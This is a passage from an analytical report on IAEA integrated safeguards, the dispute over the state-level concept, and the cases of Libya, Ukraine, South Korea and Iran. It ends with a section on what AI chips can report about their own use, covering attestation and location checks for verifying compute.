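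Spending per significant quantity barely changed and may have fallen after inflation, while spending per state or per facility rose faster. No single ratio is the right one, because a thousand extra spent fuel assemblies in an existing pond add many significant quantities but little work, while a new enrichment plant may add a great deal of work as soon as it opens. All the ratios also include Iran and other states outside integrated safeguards, so they cannot isolate what the trade saved.

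A budget comparison from 2014 has the same weakness. States under integrated safeguards held about 75% of the nuclear material but accounted for about 50% of the spending, so the IAEA spent one third as much per unit of material there as it did elsewhere. But the two groups of states differed in other ways that affect cost, so this gap does not show that integrated safeguards cut the cost by two thirds. Many of the states under integrated safeguards had large stocks of spent fuel, which is cheap to check relative to the number of significant quantities it contains. The other group included Iran and states whose declarations the IAEA was still evaluating, which would have needed more effort under any system. Comparing the cost of the same states before and after they changed over would be much more informative.

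Counts of field activity have not fallen either. The IAEA carried out 2,302 inspections in 2004, according to its *Annual Report 2004* (2005). It carried out 3,136 in-field verifications in 2023 and nearly 3,000 in 2025, but these also include design checks and complementary access, so they are not directly comparable with the 2004 count.

The IAEA has also changed its unit for time. It now reports calendar days in the field, which can include days without any inspection. In 2021, about 280 inspectors spent more than 14,600 days in the field, or about 52 days each, according to the IAEA's *A day in the life of a nuclear safeguards inspector*. More than 14% of that total, 2,136 days, was quarantine, because many inspectors had to isolate during the pandemic before they could enter a plant. The total for 2023 was 14,302 days. The fall of about 300 days therefore doesn't show whether integrated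 safeguards reduced inspection effort, and inspectors may well have spent more days inside facilities in 2023 than in 2021.

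## Why did some states object to the state-level concept?

The states that gained from integrated safeguards had all accepted the Additional Protocol and satisfied the IAEA about their whole nuclear programme. The IAEA also wanted to tailor inspections in states that had done neither. In 2012 several governments, especially Russia's, began to ask who would decide how much inspection each state needed, and on what evidence.

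### How the dispute began

The state-level concept is the idea of planning safeguards around a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole, rather than facility by facility. According to the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), the agency first used the term in its report on safeguards for 2004. At that time, the agency was applying the concept in states with integrated safeguards and said it would extend it to all other states with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. It made little progress on this for years. In 2013, all 53 states with a tailored plan, called a state-level approach, already had the broader conclusion.

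The extension got more attention in 2010, when the IAEA's strategy for 2012 to 2017 called for a state-level approach for every state with a comprehensive agreement. That November Herman Nackaerts, the head of the Department of Safeguards, told a symposium that the agency's methods were some twenty years old and needed further development. Mayhew's 2020 study, *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today*, draws on interviews with former officials and diplomats and concludes that the speech made an existing practice sound new.

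In June 2012 the Board of Governors, a body of 35 governments, discussed the yearly safeguards report, which gave more detail than earlier reports on how the state-level concept worked. Several governments said they could not tell how the concept differed from integrated safeguards, or where the IAEA was already using it. Mayhew reports that even senior IAEA officials contradicted each other at a later Board meeting, where one said the two terms meant different things and another said they meant the same. Some governments were also uneasy about the use of intelligence. In 2011 the Board had found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement, largely on the basis of information from the United States.

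Russia's opposition surprised many people in Vienna because it had supported the earlier reforms and the change would hardly affect inspections on its own territory, since as a nuclear-weapon state it has no comprehensive agreement. At the September 2012 General Conference, the yearly meeting of all IAEA members, the Russian delegation accused the agency's Secretariat (its staff) of taking decisions "behind closed doors".

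Hibbs (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, connects the new tone with a July 2012 speech in which President Vladimir Putin told his ambassadors to defend national interests more vigorously. Russian diplomats also knew that former staff of American government laboratories and agencies had done much to shape safeguards. The speech cannot explain the whole dispute, because governments had already raised questions in June. Russia's objections could be sound whatever its motives, and Hibbs thought its questions were good ones that the IAEA had to answer.

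Director General Yukiya Amano submitted an eleven-page report in August 2013 at the General Conference's request. Many Board members supported it, but critics were so hostile that one former diplomat called the episode "the big fight". The Board took note of the report and of Amano's promise to write a longer one.

Tero Varjoranta, who replaced Nackaerts in October 2013, spent much of the next year consulting governments. The IAEA invited written comments and received 18 replies, including ones from Brazil, Cuba, India, Iran, Russia, South Africa and the United States. Between January and July 2014 it held six technical meetings for all members, most of them with 90 to 100 representatives. It also held 17 meetings with individual governments, partly so they could raise confidential matters. At the February meeting, on the concept's scope and objectives, 23 delegations spoke, but only nine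 spoke in April, on the information the IAEA uses and how it protects it. The agency had planned to publish its supplementary report by June but postponed it until August to allow more time for consultation.

### Uniform rules and the Secretariat's discretion

Russia made its fullest public case two months after the supplementary report, in Berdennikov's (2014) *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, a speech to an IAEA symposium. He argued that the old system had been hard to politicise because the type of facility and the amount and type of material determined how often inspectors came, regardless of a government's alliances. No rule allowed officials to punish an unfriendly country with extra visits. He warned that once the Secretariat set the frequency for each country separately, safeguards could be used to pressure some governments and reward others for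 their loyalty.

Two groups of analysts working on different countries may give the same fact different weight, even when both act in good faith. A fixed timetable does not allow them that discretion.

The IAEA responded with a list of six state-specific factors, the only features of a country that may influence its state-level approach and the planning of inspections there.

| Factor | What the IAEA may consider | What it can affect |
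|---|---|---|
| Type of agreement and safeguards conclusion | Whether the state has the broader conclusion | Whether integrated safeguards are available |
| Nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities | Facilities, material, research, ability to build enrichment or reprocessing plants | Which routes to weapon material get priority |
| Technical capabilities of the national or regional accounting system | Its own inspections and measuring equipment | Joint inspections, use of national data |
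| The IAEA's ability to use certain measures | Whether remote monitoring or unannounced inspections are practicable | The choice of measures |
| Cooperation between the state and the IAEA | Punctual reports, visas, access, answers to questions | The focus, frequency and intensity of checks |
| The IAEA's experience in the state | Power cuts, late shipment of samples, unresolved anomalies | The choice, frequency and intensity of measures |

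In its 2013 report, the IAEA said that it assessed these factors objectively, did not use them to rate or grade states, and left out political considerations. It also said that when it analysed how a state could acquire weapon material, it did not judge whether the government intended to do so. Two countries with the same reactors, laboratories and skills should therefore get the same analysis, even if one has threatened its neighbours.

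Berdennikov was glad that the analysis would stop at nuclear material and not extend to weapon design, because an agency that studied weapon design might end up spreading the knowledge. But he called the factors on cooperation and experience subjective, since they rest on the Secretariat's opinion. He thought "related technical capabilities" was so vague that almost anything could count as one. He also pointed out that the IAEA had fixed the list of headings but had given the contents under each only as examples, which it could change without asking the Board.

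He was right about the contents, because the IAEA introduces its description of technical capabilities with the words "may include, for example". His complaint about cooperation needs more care. The dates on which a report arrived or a consulate issued a visa are facts, but deciding how much weight to give them takes judgement.

Two states might both have the broader conclusion and run the same type of reactor, but one answers the IAEA's questions within two weeks while the other takes four months because its nuclear authority has three employees. The Safeguards Criteria would have given both reactors the same inspections. Under a state-level approach, the slow replies could justify more checks in the second country. Anyone can confirm the delay, but no published rule determines whether it should lead to three more visits, one or none. An evaluation group could give technical reasons for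 any of these. It might also be more willing to accept a small staff as an excuse from a government it trusted, without anyone mentioning politics.

A return to uniform rules would remove this discretion, but inspectors would again have to visit every power reactor each quarter, including those in countries with no sign of a reprocessing plant. Alternatively, the IAEA could publish a formula that converts each factor into a number of visits. Governments could then check that the IAEA treated them alike, but a government that meant to cheat could use the formula to work out where inspectors would look least.

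### Information from other governments

A state evaluation may include information that other governments, organisations or individuals volunteer about the state, which IAEA documents call third-party information. Berdennikov objected that the 2014 report contained no mechanism to guarantee that this information was accurate or authentic, so members had to trust the Secretariat's choice. He said that a hostile government could plant a false allegation, and that intelligence services might use the IAEA to check their own secret reports, as if the Department of Safeguards were one of their branches.

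He wanted the Secretariat to disclose the origin of any information it used other than its own inspection data, and to be ready to defend that information in an open debate at the Board. He also wanted it to accept information from third parties only if they supplied it officially and openly.

Iraq shows that the danger is real. Before the 2003 war, the United States embraced allegations that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapon programme. The IAEA looked for signs of such a programme and correctly found none. But Hibbs notes that in 2002 Russia itself gave the agency information that supported the agency's doubts about the allegations. Russia had also disclosed information about the apartheid government's weapon activities in South Africa in the early 1990s. Information from other governments can therefore expose false claims as well as spread them, and a ban on confidential sources might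 have deprived the IAEA of some of this help.

In its reply, the IAEA stressed how little of this information it uses. Each year it received about 700,000 entries in states' accounting reports and about 2,100 declarations under Additional Protocols, but only about 150 reports of refused requests to buy nuclear equipment or material. These proportions are not very reassuring, because a single photograph of a hidden plant, or a single forgery, can matter more than all the accounting entries.

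The agency's procedure is a better answer. Specialists judge how credible the source is, whether the technical details make sense and whether the matter concerns safeguards. If they decide to pursue it, they always approach the accused state first. The IAEA acknowledged that some third-party information had proved not credible, while other reports had been accurate.

A false report can do harm even if the analysts doubt it. The IAEA has to resolve its questions before it can draw the broader conclusion, so an allegation that nobody can quickly disprove may delay the conclusion and the resulting reduction in inspections. The government can let inspectors see a supposed workshop if the report gives its address, but it has nothing to show them if the allegation is only that a workshop exists somewhere in the north of the country. The accused state therefore needs to know as much of the allegation's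 substance as possible.

Berdennikov's remedy would often undermine the investigation, however. If a government told the IAEA that its neighbour was assembling centrifuges in a warehouse, an open debate at the Board would warn the people there before any inspector arrived, and might expose the informant. Governments would soon stop passing on such reports. Disclosing a scientific article or a commercial satellite image does little harm, so the real disagreement is about secret intelligence. The IAEA promised to check such intelligence carefully and approach the accused state early, but it did not promise to name the source. A government that distrusts the Secretariat cannot independently confirm that the checking took place.

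### Who had authorised the change?

Some critics claimed that the IAEA's authority to look for undeclared material came only from the Additional Protocol, which would mean the agency had no authority to evaluate a state as a whole if that state had not joined the protocol. Rockwood rejected this claim in *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2014). Her evidence is strong, although she was defending a policy she had helped to carry out while responsible for the legal side of IAEA safeguards, a role she held until late 2013.

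The model agreement gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. In the 1970 and 1971 negotiations, one government proposed limiting inspections to the material a state reported, and the others rejected this. In September 1991 the Board asked the Director General to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete as well as correct. In February 1992 it reaffirmed the general right to do so, and a year later, still before the Protocol was drafted, it called for the same check on North Korea's first declaration.

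Critics answered that some of these decisions concerned single countries, and that others were summaries by the Board's chairman rather than formal decisions. Rockwood replied that all comprehensive agreements are the same in substance, and that the Board had used chairman's summaries even to deal with Iraq's and Romania's breaches of their agreements. The IAEA still needed the Protocol because the older agreement imposes the duty but provides few tools for carrying it out, such as special inspections, whereas the Protocol provides regular access to information and places.

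Another group of critics accepted that the IAEA could follow up signs of hidden activity but denied that it could search for them. On that reading, the agency would have to wait for evidence to turn up. Rockwood feared that a state with no Protocol, such as Iran, could use this argument to block investigations, and that safeguards would return to the methods that had failed in Iraq.

Her case settles whether the IAEA may evaluate a whole state, but it does not answer Russia's objection. By October 2014 Berdennikov accepted that the Secretariat could use all relevant information and could assess signs of undeclared activity in a state without the Protocol. He argued that IAEA members, through the Board and the General Conference, had the right to set the main rules for using an evaluation to decide how many inspections a state receives. The decisions of 1991 to 1993 established what the agency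 had to verify but not how it should divide its inspections among states.

Members had approved integrated safeguards for states with the broader conclusion. In March 2002 the Board took note of the framework and, according to Mayhew, asked the Director General to keep applying it as more Protocols came into force. The General Conference then asked for the framework to be applied as a priority.

The IAEA had a weaker basis for extending the concept to all other states. It could point to its report on 2004, to General Conference resolutions that from 2006 urged it to use state-level approaches, and to the power the Board gives the Director General when it approves a safeguards agreement. Specialists disagree about what it means when the Board "takes note" of a document. Rockwood calls the phrase neutral, while Mayhew writes that it usually means approval. Mayhew also argues that a technical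 change in safeguards, unlike a new legal power, doesn't need the Board's approval. That may be legally correct, but governments could reasonably see the division of inspections between countries as more than a technical matter. In 2013 the General Conference asked for a supplementary report for the Board's "consideration and action", but when the IAEA submitted the report, it recommended only that the Board take note of it.

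The supplementary report promised that state-level approaches would create no new rights or obligations and would not change the interpretation of existing ones. A government can enforce this promise by comparing any request with its agreement and refusing whatever goes further. But the promise limits inspections only loosely. In 1982 the IAEA had agreed with states on only about a quarter of the person-days of inspection that the agreements permitted. If the gap is still wide, the IAEA could inspect a country much more before it needed any new right.

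### Would inspectors move from trusted states to distrusted ones?

The IAEA's budget had not kept pace with its workload, so critics could expect the agency to use the inspection days it saved in some countries to inspect others more heavily. That prospect mattered most to states with a comprehensive agreement but no Protocol, including Argentina and Brazil. According to Mayhew, some governments suspected that the state-level concept was a "back door" for applying the Protocol's measures in countries that had never accepted it.

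Berdennikov argued on behalf of states in that position, although Russia was not one of them. He feared that the Secretariat might step up its checks in such a state on the pretext of pursuing signs of hidden activity, and never end them. He asked for a fixed procedure in which the Secretariat would first ask the state for an explanation and, if the answer did not satisfy it, report to the Board for a decision.

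The IAEA agreed with him about the first step, but it did not promise to wait for a Board decision before following up further within its existing rights. It also said that the concept was no substitute for a Protocol and was not meant to shift effort from one group of states to another. For states without the broader conclusion, the Safeguards Criteria would remain the main basis for inspections at declared sites. In its 2013 report, the IAEA added that it did not expect this inspection effort to change from year to year for a state with no Protocol. This assurance is among the easiest to test, since each government knows how often inspectors come.

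By 2014 the IAEA was already spending its money very unevenly in relation to the material it checked:

| States with a comprehensive agreement | Share of material under safeguards | Share of safeguards budget |
|---|---|---|
| 53 under integrated safeguards | 75% | About 50% |
| 54 with a Protocol but no broader conclusion | About 2% | About 8% |
| 55 with no Protocol in force | 2% | More than 20% |

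For the same amount of material, the agency spent at least fifteen times as much in states without a Protocol as in those under integrated safeguards. The figures do not prove that it moved effort from one group to the other, because they cover only one point in time and the group without a Protocol included Iran.

A state's share of inspections can also rise while its number of inspections stays the same. If two groups of states each have 100 visits a year, and visits to one group fall to 40, the other group's share rises from half to about 71%. The IAEA would say that it lacks the evidence to relax its checks in the group that still has 100 visits. Governments there might answer that joining the Protocol is voluntary and that they are being penalized for declining. Both descriptions are accurate, and the inequality comes from the trade itself, which offers fewer visits only to states that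 disclose more. The IAEA could not remove it by wording its report more carefully.

### Plans that other governments cannot read

Discrimination is hard to prove or disprove without comparing countries, and governments cannot make that comparison because each state-level approach is an internal IAEA document. The agency discusses the relevant parts with the state concerned, especially those about work on site, but does not share the rest. Brazil can count the inspections at its own plants, but it cannot read the plan for Japan to check whether IAEA analysts gave the same facts the same weight. It has to rely on the agency's uniform procedures, training and internal reviews, which are good practice but are all run by the Secretariat.

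The IAEA keeps its plans secret because a plan that ranked the routes to a weapon by priority would show a government which routes the IAEA watched least. Outside reviewers could, however, compare several plans in confidence.

In September 2014 the General Conference improved the position of individual states by adopting a resolution by consensus. It said that state-level approaches required close consultation with the state, and the state's agreement to the practical arrangements for any new measures on site. Berdennikov called this a serious improvement, because he had feared that the Secretariat would use consultations to announce what it had already decided. A government can now negotiate over where a camera goes or how inspectors enter a site at short notice, but it doesn't learn from this how its neighbours are treated.

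### The extension goes ahead

The supplementary report was well received, even by some of the strongest critics. Berdennikov called it a good basis for further work, though he wanted the contents of the six factors fixed and expected a progress report within a year. Under the 2014 resolution, the IAEA was to begin with the 53 states already under integrated safeguards. It finished updating their state-level approaches in 2016 and wrote 11 for other states that year. In 2017 it wrote 62 more, including 28 for states that had a comprehensive agreement and no Protocol. By the end of 2019, the IAEA had largely carried out the disputed plan, under closer scrutiny than before. According to Mayhew, 131 states then had a state-level approach, and they held 97% of the nuclear material under safeguards in states with comprehensive agreements.

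In 2018 the Director General reported to the Board on the lessons of using the updated approaches in states under integrated safeguards (GOV/2018/20). In November 2020 Valery Bytchkov and Jill Cooley, who had both written on safeguards design, published a joint paper on the state-level concept as part of a Russian-American expert dialogue. Mayhew wrote in December 2020 that members were still debating the concept.

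The standard processing times in the IAEA's revised 2024 procedure reduce the discretion that worried Berdennikov, because two evaluation groups that start from the same facts are less likely to reach different results. Each group still has to judge how capable a country is of building a hidden plant, and the standard times don't help it decide how many extra visits should follow a slow reply.

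## What happens when the conclusion fails or the information stops?

Fewer inspections are justified only while the IAEA can renew the broader conclusion, which it must do every year. If it cannot, Cooley wrote, the IAEA would take corrective action, which "could include" returning to the traditional level of inspections while the Protocol's declarations and access rules still apply. The return is not automatic, so the IAEA can choose a smaller step if the problem is a late declaration rather than a suspicious building.

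The IAEA reports its safeguards conclusions for each calendar year in the following spring. The *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (2015) is dated 6 May 2015, and the *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) is dated 6 May 2019. A problem that arose in January 2018 might therefore have taken sixteen months to appear as a missing conclusion. But the Director General can report to the Board sooner, and analysts can ask for extra visits as soon as they notice something.

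### How quickly could inspectors return?

The designers of integrated safeguards required inspectors to remain able to re-establish a full inventory within the old timeliness period, which is three months for spent fuel. In the hypothetical country with twenty reactors, inspectors would have to count the fuel at all twenty in that time, which would take about 50 person-days at about 2.5 person-days a visit. Returning to quarterly visits would add 56 visits and about 140 person-days a year, roughly what three inspectors spend in the field annually. For one country, staff numbers are unlikely to be the main obstacle.

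Inspectors can see the fuel in a reactor core only during refuelling. If someone has broken the seal on the core, inspectors may have to wait a year or two to check the fuel, or ask the operator to shut the reactor down early. They would also have to recount the fuel in the ponds at every visit until technicians reinstalled the cameras there.

The state controls much of what inspectors need to return quickly. In 2018 a number of states restricted the IAEA's access to locations, material or records, and in some the agency had trouble getting its equipment through customs. A state can also refuse particular inspectors, as Iran did in 2023 when it withdrew its acceptance of several experienced ones. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), this directly and seriously affected the agency's work, particularly at the enrichment plants.

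The IAEA can expand its work quickly when a government is willing. Iran and six other countries reached an interim nuclear agreement in November 2013, and the IAEA began to monitor it on 20 January 2014. The IAEA reported that the new task roughly doubled its verification work in Iran. In North Korea, inspectors have done no work since April 2009. The IAEA set up a team for North Korea in August 2017, and the team has written procedures, trained inspectors for the first visits and made sure that equipment is available. It cannot go until the governments concerned reach a political agreement, North Korea asks for the inspectors and the Board approves. Neither country was under integrated safeguards, but both cases suggest that how quickly inspectors can return depends more on the government than on the agency.

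### The two states that lost the conclusion

Of the 65 states that had the broader conclusion for 2014, 63 also had it for 2023. The exceptions were Libya and Ukraine, which both had armed conflict between those years. The table compares them with South Korea and Iran, using the IAEA's reports for four years.

| State | 2014 | 2018 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | Conclusion and integrated safeguards | Both | Neither | Neither |
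| Ukraine | Conclusion and integrated safeguards | Both | Both | Neither |
| South Korea | Conclusion and integrated safeguards | Both | Both | Both |
| Iran | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |

In 2004 the IAEA reported that Libya had failed to declare imported nuclear material, what it had done with the material, and where. Libya had also received documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. Ten years later, it was under integrated safeguards. A state that has hidden nuclear activities can therefore qualify if it discloses enough and the IAEA can check its account.

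The IAEA did not draw the conclusion for Libya for 2019. It also left Libya off its list of states under integrated safeguards for any part of that year, which suggests the change took effect quickly. It put Libya in a group of 62 states whose evaluations it had not completed. The group also includes states that recently joined the Protocol, so readers cannot tell from the grouping alone whether a state lost the conclusion or never had it.

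Inspectors had struggled for years to reach Libya's stock of uranium ore concentrate. The Arms Control Association reported that they had last visited the store in 2011 and planned to return one December, but the IAEA did not confirm that the visit took place. They postponed a visit planned for 2022 because of the security situation. In March 2023 they reached the site, which the Libyan government did not control, and found that ten drums holding about 2.5 tons of natural uranium were missing, according to Gulf News' *2.5 tons of natural uranium missing from Libyan site*.

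Forces in eastern Libya then announced that they had found the drums near the warehouse. The IAEA went back and confirmed that it could account for almost all the uranium, as Mining Weekly reported in *IAEA confirms almost all missing uranium in Libya now accounted for*. The amount that had gone missing was about a quarter of a significant quantity, and it would have needed conversion and enrichment before use in a weapon.

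Libya had already left integrated safeguards by 2019, so they did not cause the delay. Quarterly visits would not have applied to the drums either, since ore concentrate is outside ordinary accountancy, but a visit was still needed to discover the loss.

Ukraine, which has 15 operable reactors at four power stations, is a more relevant case for power reactors. *Attacks on nuclear installations in Ukraine and the response missions*, by Fedchenko, Maksymenko and Sinovets, describes how all four stations came under attack in 2022 and Russian forces occupied two nuclear power plants. Ukraine had the conclusion for 2019 but not for 2023 or 2025. The European Union noted that in 2025 the IAEA still could not verify some of the declared material.

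Under the old timetable, inspectors would have to make 45 interim visits a year to Ukraine's 15 reactors, in addition to the annual checks. Ukraine lost the broader conclusion because of the fighting, which also makes each visit harder and more dangerous. The designers of integrated safeguards planned for the IAEA losing trust in a state, but apparently not for inspectors being unable to fully reach a state it still trusted.

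For 2023, the IAEA still did enough work on site to conclude that Ukraine's declared material remained in peaceful activities, and it drew a conclusion for 2025 as well. The IAEA can evidently reach this narrower finding despite some gaps in verification, but it has not published the size of those gaps.

### What South Korea declared

South Korea was not under integrated safeguards in 2004. Its Additional Protocol had entered into force that February, and officials were preparing the first declarations when they learned that scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. The government told the IAEA in August. In November, the IAEA reported to its Board that the scientists had produced about 0.2 grams of uranium, enriched to about 10% on average and 77% at most. It also reported that scientists had separated less than a gram of plutonium in an experiment in the early 1980s. South Korea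 had reported neither experiment at the time.

The laser work took place at the country's main nuclear research institute, where inspectors already had declared material to check. More frequent visits probably would not have revealed it. The enriched uranium contained about 0.02 grams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of the 25 kg in a significant quantity and too little to show up in any material balance. Officials discovered the work because they had to ask their own laboratories about research under the Protocol.

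The disclosure supports the claim that wider declarations can reveal things accountancy misses, but it depended on the government choosing to report what it found. Officials who wanted to protect a weapon programme would have left the lasers out, and the IAEA would have had to notice a contradiction elsewhere. South Korea later received the broader conclusion and was under integrated safeguards by 2014.

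### Iran and the loss of monitoring

Iran's case shows what a verifier loses when a government withdraws information one piece at a time. It isn't evidence of whether integrated safeguards work, because the IAEA has never drawn the broader conclusion for Iran.

| Date | What happened | Effect on the IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2016 | Monitoring under Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement began, and Iran applied the Protocol provisionally | Wider declarations and access, and monitoring of centrifuge production |
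| 23 February 2021 | Iran stopped carrying out the agreement and applying the Protocol | Loss of the additional declarations and access |
| June 2022 | Iran removed all the cameras and other equipment that monitored the agreement | No further record of centrifuge production |
| 2023 | Iran allowed cameras at workshops in Esfahan but withheld their data | Recordings that the IAEA could not see |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States attacked nuclear sites | Loss of access to key facilities |
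| 28 February 2026 | A second war began, with further attacks on nuclear sites | By November, a September visit to the Bushehr power station was the only recent access |

The IAEA first lost information about things that an ordinary safeguards agreement does not cover well. After Iran removed the equipment, the agency lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stocks of centrifuges, two of their main components (rotors and bellows), heavy water and ore concentrate. This left it with a poor picture of the machines that could enrich more uranium in secret. It still had a reasonable picture of the uranium itself because inspectors kept visiting Iran's declared nuclear material, and for 2023 it concluded that this material remained in peaceful activities.

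From June 2025 the IAEA also lost much of its information about the uranium. Its Director General told the Board that by November inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had not affected, but full inspections had not resumed. The IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the declared material at several Iranian sites.

In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no declared material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The Board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September. Before the first attacks, Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, containing about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had not verified this material for seventeen months, although its timeliness goal is one month.

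Iran's deputy foreign minister has ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ends for good and the United States meets Iran's demands, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). The IAEA's Director General had said in October that there was no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild those sites. The agency can therefore still learn something about buildings from outside, but it cannot learn how much uranium is in a container or where the container has gone.

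Iran declared another enrichment plant on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit it the next day, but the first war began and the attacks prevented the visit. According to *Iran* (Libnanews, 2026), the IAEA still does not know exactly where in Esfahan the plant is. The IAEA can no longer rule out diversion, though none of this is evidence that Iran has diverted anything.

### Why new cameras cannot fill an old gap

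Continuity of knowledge works by addition. Suppose inspectors want to know how many centrifuge rotors a country has:

Rotors now = last verified total + rotors made during the gap + rotors made since − rotors destroyed

A new camera at the workshop can record only the rotors made after it is installed. If the workshop could make up to 200 rotors a month and went unrecorded for ten months, it might have made anywhere from none to 2,000. If the operator presents 1,200 rotors and matching records, inspectors can count the rotors, but the count does not rule out another 800 in a warehouse. By Cochran's 2005 estimates, about 180 centrifuges of an older type could turn reactor fuel into one significant quantity of weapon material in a year.

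The camera might run perfectly for the next five years without reducing that uncertainty. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as purchases of the special metal for the rotors, the workshop's electricity use or interviews with its staff. This evidence can narrow the range, but the government will have had time to prepare its answers.

Some gaps in the record are easier to repair than others. If a camera at a reactor pond stops recording, inspectors can count the spent fuel again, because they already have a list of every assembly and each one is large and intensely radioactive. If every assembly is there, the gap hardly matters. In Iran, however, inspectors would need access to damaged buildings to recount the enriched uranium, and they might be unable to tell material lost in an attack from material removed beforehand.

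A recording that the state withholds is also better than no recording. If Iran later handed over the data from the Esfahan cameras, with the signatures and running numbers intact, the IAEA could recover the history from the day it installed the cameras, but not from the months between the removal of the old equipment and the installation of the new.

### Remote data in a pandemic and a war

In 2021 the IAEA had remote monitoring at 148 facilities and good reason to limit travel, but its inspectors still travelled. They spent 2,136 days in quarantine, an average of more than seven each. Excluding quarantine, they spent about 12,500 days in the field, 8% fewer than the 13,611.5 days the IAEA counted for 2018.

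The IAEA probably would not have accepted such long waits if transmitted data could have replaced the visits. A camera can keep an earlier count valid, but it cannot measure what is inside a container or repair itself. Ordinary reactors without a permanent camera at the pond depended even more on inspectors being able to travel. If inspectors miss the annual check at such a reactor, only the seal on the core preserves any of the previous year's count. The 2021 figures do not show how many checks would have lapsed without remote monitoring, so they are better evidence of its limits than of its benefits.

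In Ukraine, the IAEA lost monitoring data when it lost access. On 8 March 2022 it announced that it was no longer receiving data from its monitoring systems at Chornobyl, which Russian forces then occupied. In *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2023), the IAEA wrote that the first year of war had compromised all seven of its basic conditions for nuclear safety, which include staff working conditions, supply chains and communication channels. Remote monitoring depends on the same power supplies, networks and repair staff as nuclear safety does.

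If a power failure outlasts an instrument's batteries, the record will have a gap and inspectors will have to go back and count again. During the pandemic the networks kept working when travel was difficult, but a war can stop both the networks and travel at once.

### A record without known diversions

No diversion of nuclear material by a state under integrated safeguards has become public. This is partly true by definition, because the IAEA keeps a state under integrated safeguards only while it finds no indication of diversion. A state with a clear warning sign would lose the conclusion and no longer be counted as a state under integrated safeguards.

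The clean record also depends on how well the IAEA detects diversions. Suppose ten diversions had taken place, each with a 20% chance of detection, the low level in the Safeguards Criteria. The chance that the IAEA missed all ten would be about 11% (0.8¹⁰). If only two had taken place, each with a 90% chance of detection, the chance of missing both would be 1%. The record is therefore good evidence against frequent, easily detected diversions but weak evidence against a few well-hidden ones.

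Most of the states under integrated safeguards may never have wanted a nuclear weapon. Their number rose from 53 in 2014 to 71 in 2024, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, and they include states such as Monaco that have almost nothing to divert. No one had found a meaningful diversion from safeguarded facilities under the old inspection schedule, so the record cannot show that the new schedule deters governments equally well.

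Secret activity away from declared sites can take much longer to come to light than missing fuel. Iran secretly imported uranium in 1991, and the IAEA did not report it to its Board until 2003, 12 years later. With a similar delay, the Board would not learn until 2032 about a secret import made in 2020 by a state under integrated safeguards.

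## What can AI hardware report about its own use, and how far can the report be trusted?

An AI chip can count its own operations, measure its own temperature and sign messages with a secret key from its manufacturer. Hardware telemetry is data of this kind, whether it comes from the chips or from instruments around them. Centrifuges keep no such record, so the IAEA lost track of production when Iran removed the cameras from its centrifuge workshops.

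An AI data centre holds servers, each with several specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Fast cables join the servers into a cluster, and the building supplies electricity and removes heat. Companies use clusters mainly to train and run AI models. Training adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up a model, and a large training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Running a finished model to answer users' requests is called serving, or inference. A verifier might want to know how many chips a site has, where they are, whether anyone has altered them, and whether they are training a model or running one.

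*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. "Currently deployable" means only that a product or working prototype exists. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the literature in April 2026, and companies have since used location checks more widely.

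| Information | Who controls the source | Ansari's rating | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed identity and firmware check | Operator runs it, manufacturer holds the root key | Near-term; research needed to withstand governments | Product |
| Location from signal delay | Chip signs, outside servers time the reply | Near-term in software | Product |
| Secure count of a chip's operations | Would depend on the design | Research needed | Proposal |
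| Replayable record of a training run | Developer keeps the record | Research needed | Proposal |
| Type of job, from usage, network and power data | Cloud provider | Deployable if the provider cooperates | Tested on research data |
| Electricity use of the site | Operator, utility or verifier | Deployable for coarse checks | Ordinary meters |

### Is it a genuine, unaltered chip?

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, offers its customers a free monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. The operator installs a small program on each server, which sends data on power, temperature, use and faults to Nvidia's cloud service. The service also checks the chips' firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls them. Nvidia describes the check as follows:

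1. The program collects measurements of the chip's firmware and configuration.
2. The chip signs them, using a certificate that traces back to Nvidia.
3. The program sends them to Nvidia's attestation service.
4. The service compares them with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

The check runs daily or on demand, but only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Older Hopper chips, including the widely used H100, send telemetry without it. Intel has an attestation service that covers the H100, both singly and in groups. That goes further than Ansari's account, in which Nvidia's secure mode could not yet handle jobs spread over several chips. But confirming the identity of a group of chips is still much easier than confirming what thousands of them computed together.

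A pass means a genuine chip with the expected firmware responded. It gives no information about the job the chip was running or about chips where the operator never installed the program.

Nvidia holds the root key and the reference values, and runs the service that determines whether a chip passes. This suits a customer who wants to find faulty machines, but a foreign government or an international inspectorate would have to trust an American company and the authorities that regulate it. Nvidia has published the code for the program customers install, so outsiders can see what it collects, but they still depend on Nvidia to determine whether a chip passes.

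### Where is the chip?

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends it a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, and the message has to go there and back. Therefore:

Greatest possible distance in km = 150 × round-trip time in milliseconds

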